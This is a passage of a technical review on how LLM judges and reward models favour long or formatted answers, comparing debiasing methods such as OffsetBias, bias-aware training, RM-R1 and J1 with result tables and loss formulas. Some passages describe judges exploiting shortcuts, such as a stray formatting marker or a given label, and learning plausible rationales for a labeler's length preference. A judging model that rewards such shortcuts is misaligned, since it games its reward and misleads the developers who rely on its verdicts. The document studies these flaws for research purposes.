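To test the data, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice, once on about 268,000 ordinary examples and once on the same examples plus OffsetBias.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary data | Ordinary data plus OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cases in EvalBiasBench | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| Requests that refer to missing text (EvalBiasBench) | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
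| All of EvalBiasBench | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| LLMBar, average of the adversarial sets | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
| Human verdicts on MT-Bench | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.9% |

The judge's correct verdicts on the 34 length cases rose from 8 to 26 with ordinary data, and then to 29 with OffsetBias. Ordinary data accounted for 18 of the 21 extra correct verdicts, and the three that came with OffsetBias could be due to chance. OffsetBias made a much clearer difference on requests that refer to missing text, such as a request for a summary with nothing attached, where the right response is to ask for the text. Ordinary training had made the judge worse at these, and OffsetBias more than reversed that loss.

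Ordinary data greatly reduced the length bias, which is odd because the preferred answer in such data is usually the longer one. Park and colleagues don't explain this, but their appendices suggest some possible reasons.

One possible factor is the mix of datasets. Nearly three-quarters of the ordinary examples were scores for single answers, not comparisons. Almost two-thirds of the comparisons came from two safety datasets, in which the preferred reply is the less harmful one. A short refusal can beat a long answer that complies with a dangerous request, so length may have been a weaker clue to the preferred reply in these pairs than in general chat data.

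A change of prompt could also account for part of the 53-point gain. For most of the data, the training prompt put faithful execution of the instruction first and included a rule that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. JudgeLM's prompt had no such rule. Park and colleagues tested existing judges with those judges' own prompts but don't specify one for the untrained Llama.

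A third possibility, as with Selene, is that the judge got better at spotting faults. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to retrain the judge without the safety data, or without the rule about saying more than asked.

Length still influenced the judge trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy on LLMBar fell once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one. Park and colleagues measured that decline only for this judge, so we don't know whether OffsetBias reduced it.

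Park and colleagues' experiment with a scalar reward model is stronger evidence that OffsetBias reduces length bias. The original model, FsfairX, got 14 of the 34 length cases right. They trained a second reward model on OffsetBias and 71,500 examples from FsfairX's own training data, then merged the two models' weights equally. The merged model got 28 right. OffsetBias was the only new data, but merging can also change a model's behavior, and they didn't report a merge with a model trained on the 71,500 old examples alone.

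### How much of the gain comes from familiar tests?

The OffsetBias training data resembles some of the tests on which it helps. Its off-topic method is almost the same as the one used to build the LLMBar set in which GPT-4 altered the instructions. On that set, the OffsetBias judge scored 91.8%, above GPT-4o's 86.4%. On the LLMBar set where GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers directly, training on OffsetBias raised the judge's score only from 59.6% to 60.6%, below GPT-4o's 74.5%.

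Park and colleagues also trained judges with each half of OffsetBias removed:

| Training data | LLMBar | Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pairs | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OffsetBias | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without off-topic pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without erroneous-response pairs | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The off-topic pairs added 14 points on LLMBar and almost nothing on the other tests. Park and colleagues attribute that gain partly to the similarity between how the pairs and LLMBar were constructed. The erroneous-response pairs added three to five points on every test, so they seem more generally useful, although this comparison doesn't report results for length separately.

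A more basic limitation of EvalBiasBench is that the wrong answer in its length cases is always the longer one, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. A rise from 76.5% to 85.3% could reflect better judgment, a new bias against long answers, or both.

### Training on errors with a chosen bias

Zhou and colleagues used a more targeted approach called bias-aware training. They keep the instruction and the better answer from an ordinary preference pair, and GPT-4o writes additional wrong answers, each with a subtle error and one deliberately exaggerated feature, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. For biases that come from the context, they change the context instead, for example by adding a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. GPT-4o then checks that the original better answer is still better, and they discard the pair if it isn't.

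Two human annotators examined 100 of the resulting training examples, 15 of which targeted length. In 12 of the 15, GPT-4o had added the length feature, and in 14 the better answer was still better. The labels therefore seem sound, but about a fifth of the wrong answers meant to be long may not teach the judge much about length.

Generative judges first went through supervised fine-tuning on 100 of GPT-4o's written judgments for each type of bias, and then through GRPO. In GRPO, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair. Each judgment earns one point for a correct verdict and loses half a point for bad formatting. Training makes the judgments that score above the group's average more likely.

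The table shows their results for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. The BSR is an average over all the biases that apply to the judge, twelve for generative judges and nine for scalar ones.

| Type of judge | Training data | Accuracy before the edits | Accuracy after the edits | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | None | 71.7% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Generative | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Generative | Ordinary plus OffsetBias | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% |
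| Generative | Bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Scalar | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Scalar | Ordinary plus OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% |
| Scalar | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone barely lowered the generative judge's BSR, from 26.9% to 26.4%. Adding GRPO lowered it to 20.7% with ordinary data and to 10.8% with bias-aware data. So reinforcement learning helped even without special data, but switching to bias-aware data had a larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning may still be able to reduce bias. Zhou and colleagues trained the OffsetBias judge with supervised fine-tuning only, and its BSR was 20.5%, about the same as that of the GRPO judge trained on ordinary data.

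With the scalar judges they could change the loss function as well as the data. The ordinary judge used a hinge loss, which asks only that the better answer outscore the worse one by a set margin. The bias-aware judge used a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which compares the better answer with several worse ones at once:

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ e^(s̃ᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ the score of the original worse answer, and s̃ᵢ the score of the i-th wrong answer written to show a bias. The temperature τ controls how much a given gap in scores affects the loss. Suppose τ is 1, the better answer scores 2, the original worse answer scores 1, and a padded wrong answer also scores 2. The fraction in brackets is 0.42 and the loss is 0.86. If the padded answer's score falls to 0, the fraction rises to 0.67 and the loss drops to 0.41. Training therefore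 penalizes most heavily the wrong answers that the judge currently scores highest.

If there are no such extra answers, the sum disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, with the scores divided by τ. The results for each combination of loss and data show which change mattered more:

| Loss | BSR with ordinary data | BSR with bias-aware data |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 33.3% | 14.4% |
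| InfoNCE | 30.4% | 12.2% |

Changing the data lowered the BSR by 18 or 19 points, compared with two or three points for changing the loss. The effect also holds for another base model, Llama 3.1 8B. A scalar judge built on it had a BSR of 31.2% with ordinary data and the hinge loss, and 9.3% with bias-aware data and the InfoNCE loss.

Zhou and colleagues give only average BSRs for the trained judges, so it is unknown how much of this improvement concerns length. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's BSR was 36.2% for length, well above its average of 26.9%. The average could have improved mainly because of large improvements on, say, formatting and flattery, with only a small one on length.

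OffsetBias did little here, even though it did well in its developers' tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't target specific biases. But their own data has an advantage on JudgeBiasBench, since it covers the same twelve biases that the benchmark tests. The training and test examples were made differently, with GPT-4o writing new wrong answers for training and Gemini editing existing ones for the test. Still, each group's data did best on the kind of test it most resembles, so a fair comparison would need a test that neither group designed.

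### A judge that distrusts long answers

Zhou and colleagues' accuracy results suggest that bias-aware training taught judges to penalize irrelevant features, a problem the BSR does not show. A judge with no bias should be about equally accurate before and after an irrelevant feature is moved to the worse answer. The untrained judge and those trained on ordinary data lost accuracy, as expected of judges that favor the feature. The bias-aware judges gained accuracy, by 5.3 points for the generative judge, 5.0 for the scalar one, and 6.5 for the scalar judge built on Llama.

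Before the edits, the scalar Qwen judge got about 75 of every 100 pairs right. The edits made about 9 of those verdicts wrong, but they also corrected about 14 of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts, which is more than half. The simplest explanation is that the judge now treats the feature as a sign of a bad answer.

The training data would teach a judge to distrust the features linked to each bias. Where GPT-4o wrote answers to show a bias, the wrong answer always has the exaggerated feature, and any claimed majority always backs the wrong answer. JudgeBiasBench places the features the same way, so a judge that distrusts them scores better on it. Park and colleagues warn of this danger in their own dataset, OffsetBias. They describe it as a collection of counter-examples that naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

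Part of the gain may have less worrying explanations. Gemini's edits may have made some of the worse answers slightly worse in substance, and its filter probably left somewhat easier pairs, so even a neutral judge might gain a little. A direct check would be to put the attractive feature on the *better* answer and see whether the judge now rejects that answer. Soumik's truncated pairs could be used to check this for length, because the longer answer in each pair is the better one, but neither group ran such a test.

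Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five released reward models on school-level math problems, for which a program can check the final answer. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer at about 477 words. They then measured how often each model scored each version of the correct answer above the wrong answer.

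An older model based on DeBERTa showed the familiar bias toward long answers. It was no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was long. Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can produce a bias toward concise answers, even wrong ones.

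A 477-word solution to a school math problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one, so a judge can reasonably give it a lower score, but it shouldn't score it below a wrong answer. The study also compares finished models, so it can't prove that the curation caused the aversion.

The result does change how to read the audits. Three of the five models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose 8-billion-parameter versions had some of the lowest length BSRs in JudgeBiasBench. That test pads only the worse answer, so part of those versions' apparent resistance to padding could be a bias against long answers.

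### Using human choices as the target

Having no preference for a feature may be the wrong target for a debiased judge if people have good reason to like or dislike that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared the preferences of reward models and people on the same pairs of edited answers. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it longer, then rewrote the longer version to make it shorter. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

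When two versions of an answer differed in little besides length, four reward models preferred the longer one 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, lean toward longer answers. This difference fits the idea that voters like long answers largely for what the extra words contain.

The reward models differed from people much more on jargon and vagueness than on lists. They chose answers with added jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On both jargon and vague answers, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people also strongly favored lists, and the two disagreed only 12.6% of the time. A preference for lists that looks like a style bias may therefore sometimes accurately reflect what users want.

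All four models had trained on a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs that includes OffsetBias. Even with the counter-examples in OffsetBias, a clear gap remained between the models' preference for length and people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried counter-examples of their own. They took pairs from the models' training data, had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the rejected answer, and kept the label. For length they made 1,000 such pairs and fine-tuned each reward model on them. (They say they chose pairs in which neither answer had the feature. For length they count the longer answer as having it, so it is unclear which pairs qualified.)

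| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 points (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 points (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 points (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 points (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 points (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Lists | −10.0 points (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 points (−5.4 to +14.9) |
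| Flattery | −7.9 points (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 points (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The training closed more than half of the 26-point gap between the models' overall preference for length and people's, but the models' disagreement with people on individual pairs hardly changed. If every changed verdict moved from the longer answer to the shorter one, about 9 in every 100 verdicts changed to agree with the human majority and about 6 changed to disagree with it. The training seems to have reduced the models' general preference for length without making them much better at identifying which longer answers people dislike.

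The human verdicts limit what one can conclude from this. Three people judged each pair, and the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority, no more than random votes would produce. The overall preference for shorter answers is too strong to be chance, but the majority verdict on any single pair is unreliable. People agreed more often on the vagueness pairs, and on those the models clearly moved closer to the human verdicts.

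For lists and flattery, disagreement rose slightly, though both changes could be chance. The models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less, so training them to favor these features less moved them away from the human level. Before adding counter-examples, a developer needs to know whether the judge favors the feature more than people do.

### Costs on general benchmarks

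In the experiments so far, adding a modest amount of counter-example data has done little harm to judges' overall performance. The OffsetBias judge agreed with human verdicts on MT-Bench 77.9% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the judge trained on ordinary data. GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers in OffsetBias, so a judge could have learned to reject GPT-4's style. The MT-Bench result is some evidence against this, because the benchmark includes answers from GPT-4, and a judge that rejected them indiscriminately would probably have agreed with people less.

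The merged FsfairX model had more mixed results on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Its average rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, but most of the improvement came from a category called Chat Hard, which consists largely of LLMBar pairs and so favors OffsetBias. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. On the 24 EvalBiasBench cases where the wrong answer repeats a familiar saying or fact, the model got 14 right, down from 22. Park and colleagues take this drop to mean that their data doesn't cover every bias.

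Bharadwaj and colleagues found almost no change in RewardBench scores after training against one feature. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered scores by about 0.9%. The combined training used 500 length examples instead of 1,000, but the models' preference for the longer answer still fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, about as much as it had with 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of bias-aware data for their generative judge. RMB and RM-Bench, like RewardBench, are general tests of reward models.

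| Bias-aware pairs per four ordinary pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 75.0% | 48.3% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 72.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

One bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones halved the BSR. Adding more did not reduce it further, while scores on the general tests mostly kept falling. The BSR of 15.1% in the third row does not fit this pattern, so differences of a few points between rows may just be variation between training runs.

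That third row is the best of the five when measured by how little the edits changed the judge's accuracy. Accuracy was 76.0% before the edits and 76.2% after them, so they had almost no overall effect. With one bias-aware pair per four ordinary ones, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.4%. A developer who chose the mix with the lowest BSR would have ended up with a judge that seems to have overcorrected.

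Bias-aware training lowered scores slightly but consistently on JudgeBench, the test of hard questions with one correct answer. Compared with ordinary training, the drop was 3.7 points for the generative Qwen judge, 2.6 for the scalar Qwen judge and 4.0 for the scalar Llama judge. Each drop is within the margin of error for 350 pairs. Losing length as a clue probably doesn't explain the drops, because length is little help on that test. Scores for the two scalar judges rose or held steady on the other three tests.

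### Balanced counter-examples

If one-sided data teaches a judge to distrust a feature, an obvious remedy is to balance the data so that the feature doesn't predict whether an answer is right or wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) with a different bias, the tendency to follow majority opinion. They added statements such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions. Half of the statements supported the right answer and half supported a wrong one, so that the model would not learn that the popular answer is always wrong.

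Qwen3-4B was trained on these questions with GRPO, using a reward that penalized following the statement to a wrong answer and gave no bonus for agreeing with it when it was right. The model's accuracy against a misleading majority rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and it stayed accurate when the majority was right. It also became much less sensitive to irrelevant text in the prompt, though its training had not included such text.

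The equivalent for length would be a training set in which the longer answer wins half the time, however large the difference in length. Singhal and colleagues' balanced sets met this condition, but balancing them discarded pairs and lowered accuracy. Adding both padded wrong answers and fuller right ones would avoid discarding data. A method called Crome appears to take a similar approach. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes it as using edited answers to teach a reward model to distinguish real improvements in quality from superficial changes of style.

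*DynaCF* (2026) edits the winning answer instead of the losing one, and only when the winner is much longer, since length could then plausibly explain the win. It cuts redundant text while keeping the main point, to test how sensitive the reward model is to the change. It rejects shortened versions that share too little wording with the original and, for some kinds of task, those that lose any of its numbers. If no shortened version passes, the pair keeps its original training weight. The method should therefore avoid penalizing long answers that contain no redundant text, which one-sided counter-examples can't ensure.

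## Does it help if the judge writes out its reasoning and is trained by reinforcement learning?

Judges that reason before giving a verdict have shown a weaker preference for long, formatted answers than the scalar reward models of 2024. Reasoning improves accuracy most in mathematics, where the judge can work out the answer itself. Ordinary chat has much less evidence, and the main studies of reinforcement learning for judges did not measure length preference separately.

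### How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

A generative reward model writes its assessment one token at a time and ends with a verdict or scores, which a program extracts. Each token depends on the ones before it, so reasons written before the verdict can change it. A scalar reward model can't write out a calculation before giving its score.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built from Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model first writes the principles that matter for the request, then criticizes each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average result over several tests fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

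*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that later work has mostly made the judge's reasoning longer, often through reinforcement learning, but argues that the best way to reason depends on the task.

### Imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

The oldest method is to train the judge to imitate a teacher model's critiques, as Prometheus does. In a variant called rejection sampling, the model writes several judgments of a pair of answers with a known label, and the developers train it on the judgments that reached the right verdict. Self-Taught Evaluators (2024) used this method to train a model on its own reasoning.

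DeepSeek-GRM's training starts in a similar way. For some pairs the model almost never reached the right verdict, so Liu, Wang and colleagues also collected judgments after telling it which answer was best. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in these judgments, especially on reasoning tasks.

Preference optimization, which Selene Mini's developers used, trains the judge on a good and a bad judgment of the same pair of answers. In both methods, developers usually collect the judgments before training. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgments throughout training, and a rule scores each one by its verdict.

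Two comparisons favor reinforcement learning, at least for accuracy. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train judges on the same 22,000 pairs that had been used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, with preference optimization. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge scored 73.4%, compared with 68.1% for EvalPlanner. At 70 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.6 points.

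Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, started from an existing 7-billion-parameter judge that got 49.1% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders. This score fell to 42.9% when the judge was trained to imitate critiques from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and to 46.6% with preference optimization, but rose to 52.0% with ordinary GRPO. Imitation might have done better with a better teacher. Zhou and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, also favored GRPO over supervised fine-tuning.

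### RM-R1 step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning:

1. They gathered about 72,000 preference pairs, mostly from a public collection called Skywork, with extra pairs on code and mathematics. They dropped about 30% of the Skywork collection because the rejected answers in that part consistently contained a stray formatting marker and the chosen ones didn't. A judge could have found the winner by looking for the marker.
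2. For about 8,700 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning and a verdict. Roughly a quarter of these judgments were wrong according to the labels, mainly on harder chat requests. OpenAI's o3 then received the faulty reasoning and the correct verdict, and wrote new reasoning that led to that verdict.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reproduce these judgments.
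4. They ran GRPO on the other 64,000 pairs. The prompt tells the judge to decide first whether the request is a reasoning task or chat. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a list of criteria with weights, justifies them and applies them.

They also made versions from DeepSeek models that could already reason at length, and for these they skipped the imitation stage.

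In the GRPO stage, the judge writes seven judgments of each pair. A judgment earns R = +1 if its verdict matches the label and R = −1 if it doesn't. GRPO, which favors judgments that score above the group's average, then calculates an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose five of the seven verdicts match the label. The mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each matching judgment gets an advantage of +0.63 and the others get −1.58 each. If all seven verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. A separate penalty keeps the judge's writing close to what it was before this stage.

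J1 gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Making the reward for wrong verdicts negative should in principle leave the advantages exactly the same, since the formula for them cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues made this change, the score on RM-Bench fell from 73.4% to 70.8%. Differences of two or three points between such judges may therefore be variation between training runs.

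Chen and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only the verdict. This version scored 75.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for the full method. On RewardBench the two scored almost the same, at 90.9% and 91.4%.

### Can a judge reason its way to the labeler's taste?

RM-R1's reward depends only on whether the judge's verdict matches the label. A judgment with false reasons still earns +1 if its verdict matches, and a careful judgment earns −1 if it contradicts a wrong label.

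The labeler in the earlier example picks the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. On such pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets an average reward of 0.12 (0.56 − 0.44), while one that picks at random averages zero. Training would therefore reinforce reasons that lead to the longer answer, such as "more thorough", and the judge would learn both the labeler's preference and a plausible argument for it.

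The imitation stage carries the same risk. When o3 rewrote Claude's reasoning, it was given the labeled verdict to argue for. If some of those labels favored padded answers, o3 wrote justifications for choosing them. The rewritten cases were mostly hard chat requests, where a labeler's taste probably matters most.

One of RM-R1's examples can be read this way. A user asked two chatbots for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One listed eleven symptoms in a few words each. The other introduced the disease, explained seven symptoms and advised seeing a doctor. The second answer was labeled as better. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the list and wrote that the other answer's explanation "may be unnecessary for the client's question". RM-R1 chose the fuller answer. It gave accuracy a weight of 40% and comprehensiveness 30%, and wrote that some symptoms on the list, including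 vision loss, were not typical of the disease.

Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 judged content here, while the other judge relied on superficial features. They may be right about the list as a whole, but vision loss is a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease. In training, RM-R1's partly mistaken judgment would have earned +1, and the judgment that questioned the extra text would have earned −1.

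Writing out its reasoning may help a judge because it makes the judge check what the answers say. As the earlier calculation showed, a judge that measures quality more accurately relies less on length as a clue. Reasoning could therefore reduce a bias that the judge learned because good answers in its data tended to be long. It can't remove the labeler's own preference for long answers, because a more accurate judge will also predict that preference more accurately.

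### Labels that don't depend on taste

A developer can keep labelers' preferences out of the training data by using questions with known answers. For J4R, Xu and colleagues had three models answer mathematics and logic questions 20 times each, checked the answers against the answer key, and paired right answers with wrong ones to make about 10,000 pairs. J1's data includes 5,000 mathematics pairs of the same kind. Its other 17,000 pairs use real chat requests, and in each, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request, much like the off-topic pairs in OffsetBias.

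Such labels don't require anyone to prefer one answer's style, but length could still predict the winner. For instance, a model that gets lost in a problem might write more than one that solves it directly. The main descriptions of both datasets cover the order of the answers but don't mention balancing their lengths.

In *Long-form RewardBench*, labels based on correctness were much more weakly linked to length than labels based on GPT-4o's scores. In the mathematics section, where the developers labeled answers by checking the solutions, the better answers were only 5% longer on average than the worse ones. In the four sections where GPT-4o scored the answers, the better ones were 33% to 55% longer. The tasks also differ between these sections, so GPT-4o's preferences may not explain the gap.

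But this kind of training may not carry over to chat. J4R became more accurate on reasoning tasks, but its agreement with human judgments fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions. A second version, built from a weaker starting model, improved on both.

### Accuracy at each style level

Most papers on these judges report only overall accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues give only a total score for RM-Bench, and they try to reduce position bias, not verbosity bias. When Liu, Wang and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM less biased than scalar models, they mean its accuracy varies less across kinds of task. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring a preference for length, because they report RM-Bench results by style.

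Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected 1,327 requests in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, in its usual detailed markdown. It then removed the markdown to make a plain version and summarized that to make a concise one. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons at three levels:

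- Easy: the right answer has the richer style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style.

In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones about 400, so some Hard pairs match a short correct answer with a wrong one ten times as long. In one of the paper's examples, the correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave it 4.48 and gave a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

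A judge that ignored style would score about the same at all three levels. The last column of the table shows how far each judge falls short of this. The two Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), and the others come from Chen and colleagues. JudgeLRM is another judge trained by reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
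|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Skywork data | Scalar | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted Skywork data | Scalar | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Prompted | 74.7 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 20.6 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Own reasoning | 80.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 20.5 |
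| JudgeLRM | Reinforcement learning | 73.2 | 66.2 | 54.8 | 18.4 |
| RM-R1 7B (Qwen) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 |
| RM-R1 32B (Qwen) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| RM-R1 32B (DeepSeek) | Reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |

The larger RM-R1 judges have the smallest gaps in the table and the best accuracy at the Normal level. The small gaps alone don't establish that training caused them, because the prompted models also have much smaller gaps than the ordinary scalar ones, and the table has no row for the untrained Qwen models. It does include both the Self-Taught Evaluator and a prompted model from the same Llama family. The Self-Taught Evaluator was five to seven points more accurate at every level, but the two had the same gap.

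The training data may also explain part of RM-R1's result, since it included the OffsetBias pairs in the Skywork collection. Those pairs can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary Gemma model also trained on that collection and had a gap of 45 points. RM-R1's other data, its larger base models and its reasoning could all have contributed.

RM-R1's advantage is also much larger in mathematics than in chat. The 32-billion-parameter version built on DeepSeek got 91.8% of the mathematics pairs right, against 65.6% for INF-ORM. In chat the scores were 74.2% and 66.3%, and a scalar model trained with OffsetBias reached 71.3%. Chen and colleagues don't break the style levels down by subject, so most of RM-R1's smaller gap between style levels could come from problems that the judge can solve for itself. RM-Bench also has only 129 chat requests, and its style levels mix length with markdown.

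### Closing the gap without written reasoning

Wang, Donoway and Murfet narrowed the gap between a scalar model's Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by reweighting its training pairs. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the model's errors at each level, chose weights meant to improve Hard at the expense of Easy, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, and fell by 14.0 on Easy and 1.5 on Normal.

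The reweighted model relied less on style but was no better at finding errors. The larger RM-R1 judges have a similar gap but far higher accuracy at the Normal level, as expected if they recognize more of the errors. The researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench, so its results probably overstate how well the method works. On a separate test, RewardBench 2, the reweighted model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

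A judge can also score high on Hard because its bias is reversed. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested as a reward model, scored 69.4% on Hard, close to the Qwen version of RM-R1 32B. But it scored only 57.5% on Easy, so it seems to have favored the plainer answer.

A judge can resist the influence of style without writing out its reasoning. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, a newer series of scalar models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, has state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Judges that do reason can still be swayed by length. In JudgeBiasBench, 30.5% of the correct verdicts from o4-mini, which reasons before answering, became incorrect when padding was added.

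### Finding errors in long answers

If reasoning works by checking content, it should help less when the judge can't find the error. *Long-form RewardBench* planted false or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The other answer in each pair had a harmless statement in the same place, so the two were about equally long. GPT-4o, the generative judge in this test, generally missed more errors as the answers grew, especially errors in the middle. A scalar Skywork model held up better in long answers, though it was best at noticing errors near the end.

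The developers also sorted 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained judges on each group. Generative judges tended to be more accurate when trained on longer texts, while scalar models were about equally accurate whichever group they were trained on. Including long training examples would therefore probably help a generative judge assess long reports. Both experiments measured accuracy, so neither shows whether a judge prefers the longer answer.

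The scalar models generally did well, but mathematics was again the exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90% of the mathematics pairs right, while most scalar models scored around 70%.

### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

Xu and colleagues found that judges trained by reinforcement learning still changed their verdicts on hard questions when the answers swapped places. They interpret this as guessing. Their remedy has the judge write 16 judgments in each order and compares them in two ways:

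A = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of that order) / (standard deviation of that order)

A correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, with half a point added or subtracted for formatting. Suppose the judge gives 16 well-formatted verdicts for each order of the answers, and gets all 16 right in one order but only 4 in the other. A correct verdict gets an advantage of about 0.8 in the easy order and about 2.5 in the hard one, so the judge learns most from the order it usually gets wrong.

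On JudgeBench, this raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 68.9% to 81.1%. Ordinary GRPO reached 73.4%, or 77.7% when each pair appeared in both orders as separate examples. Even the best version changed its verdict on about one pair in five when the order was swapped, as did the 70-billion-parameter J1.

A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict whichever order the answers appeared in, so consistency across orders is no evidence against verbosity bias. Xu and colleagues tested their method only on order, but they describe it as suitable for any change that leaves the substance of the input alone, so one could also apply it to padded and unpadded copies of an answer.

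Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it, though length still can.

### Making a misleading cue useless

The best evidence on the kind of reward needed to stop a model from following a cue comes from the majority-opinion experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, described in the previous section. They compared training only on misleading majorities with training on a balanced mix. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B kept its original choice after they added the cue.

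| Training | Majority backs the right answer | Majority backs the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 63.6% |
| Misleading majorities only | 71.2% | 84.2% |
| Balanced | 89.7% | 80.0% |

The one-sided data taught the model to reject the majority answer even when it was right, an overcorrection that Zhou and colleagues' debiased judges also seem to show. With balanced data and a reward only for correct answers, the model was still about as easy to sway as before. Most of the improvement depended on the extra penalty for following the cue to a wrong answer. If the same holds for length, training a judge on balanced labels and rewarding it only for matching them may not remove verbosity bias.

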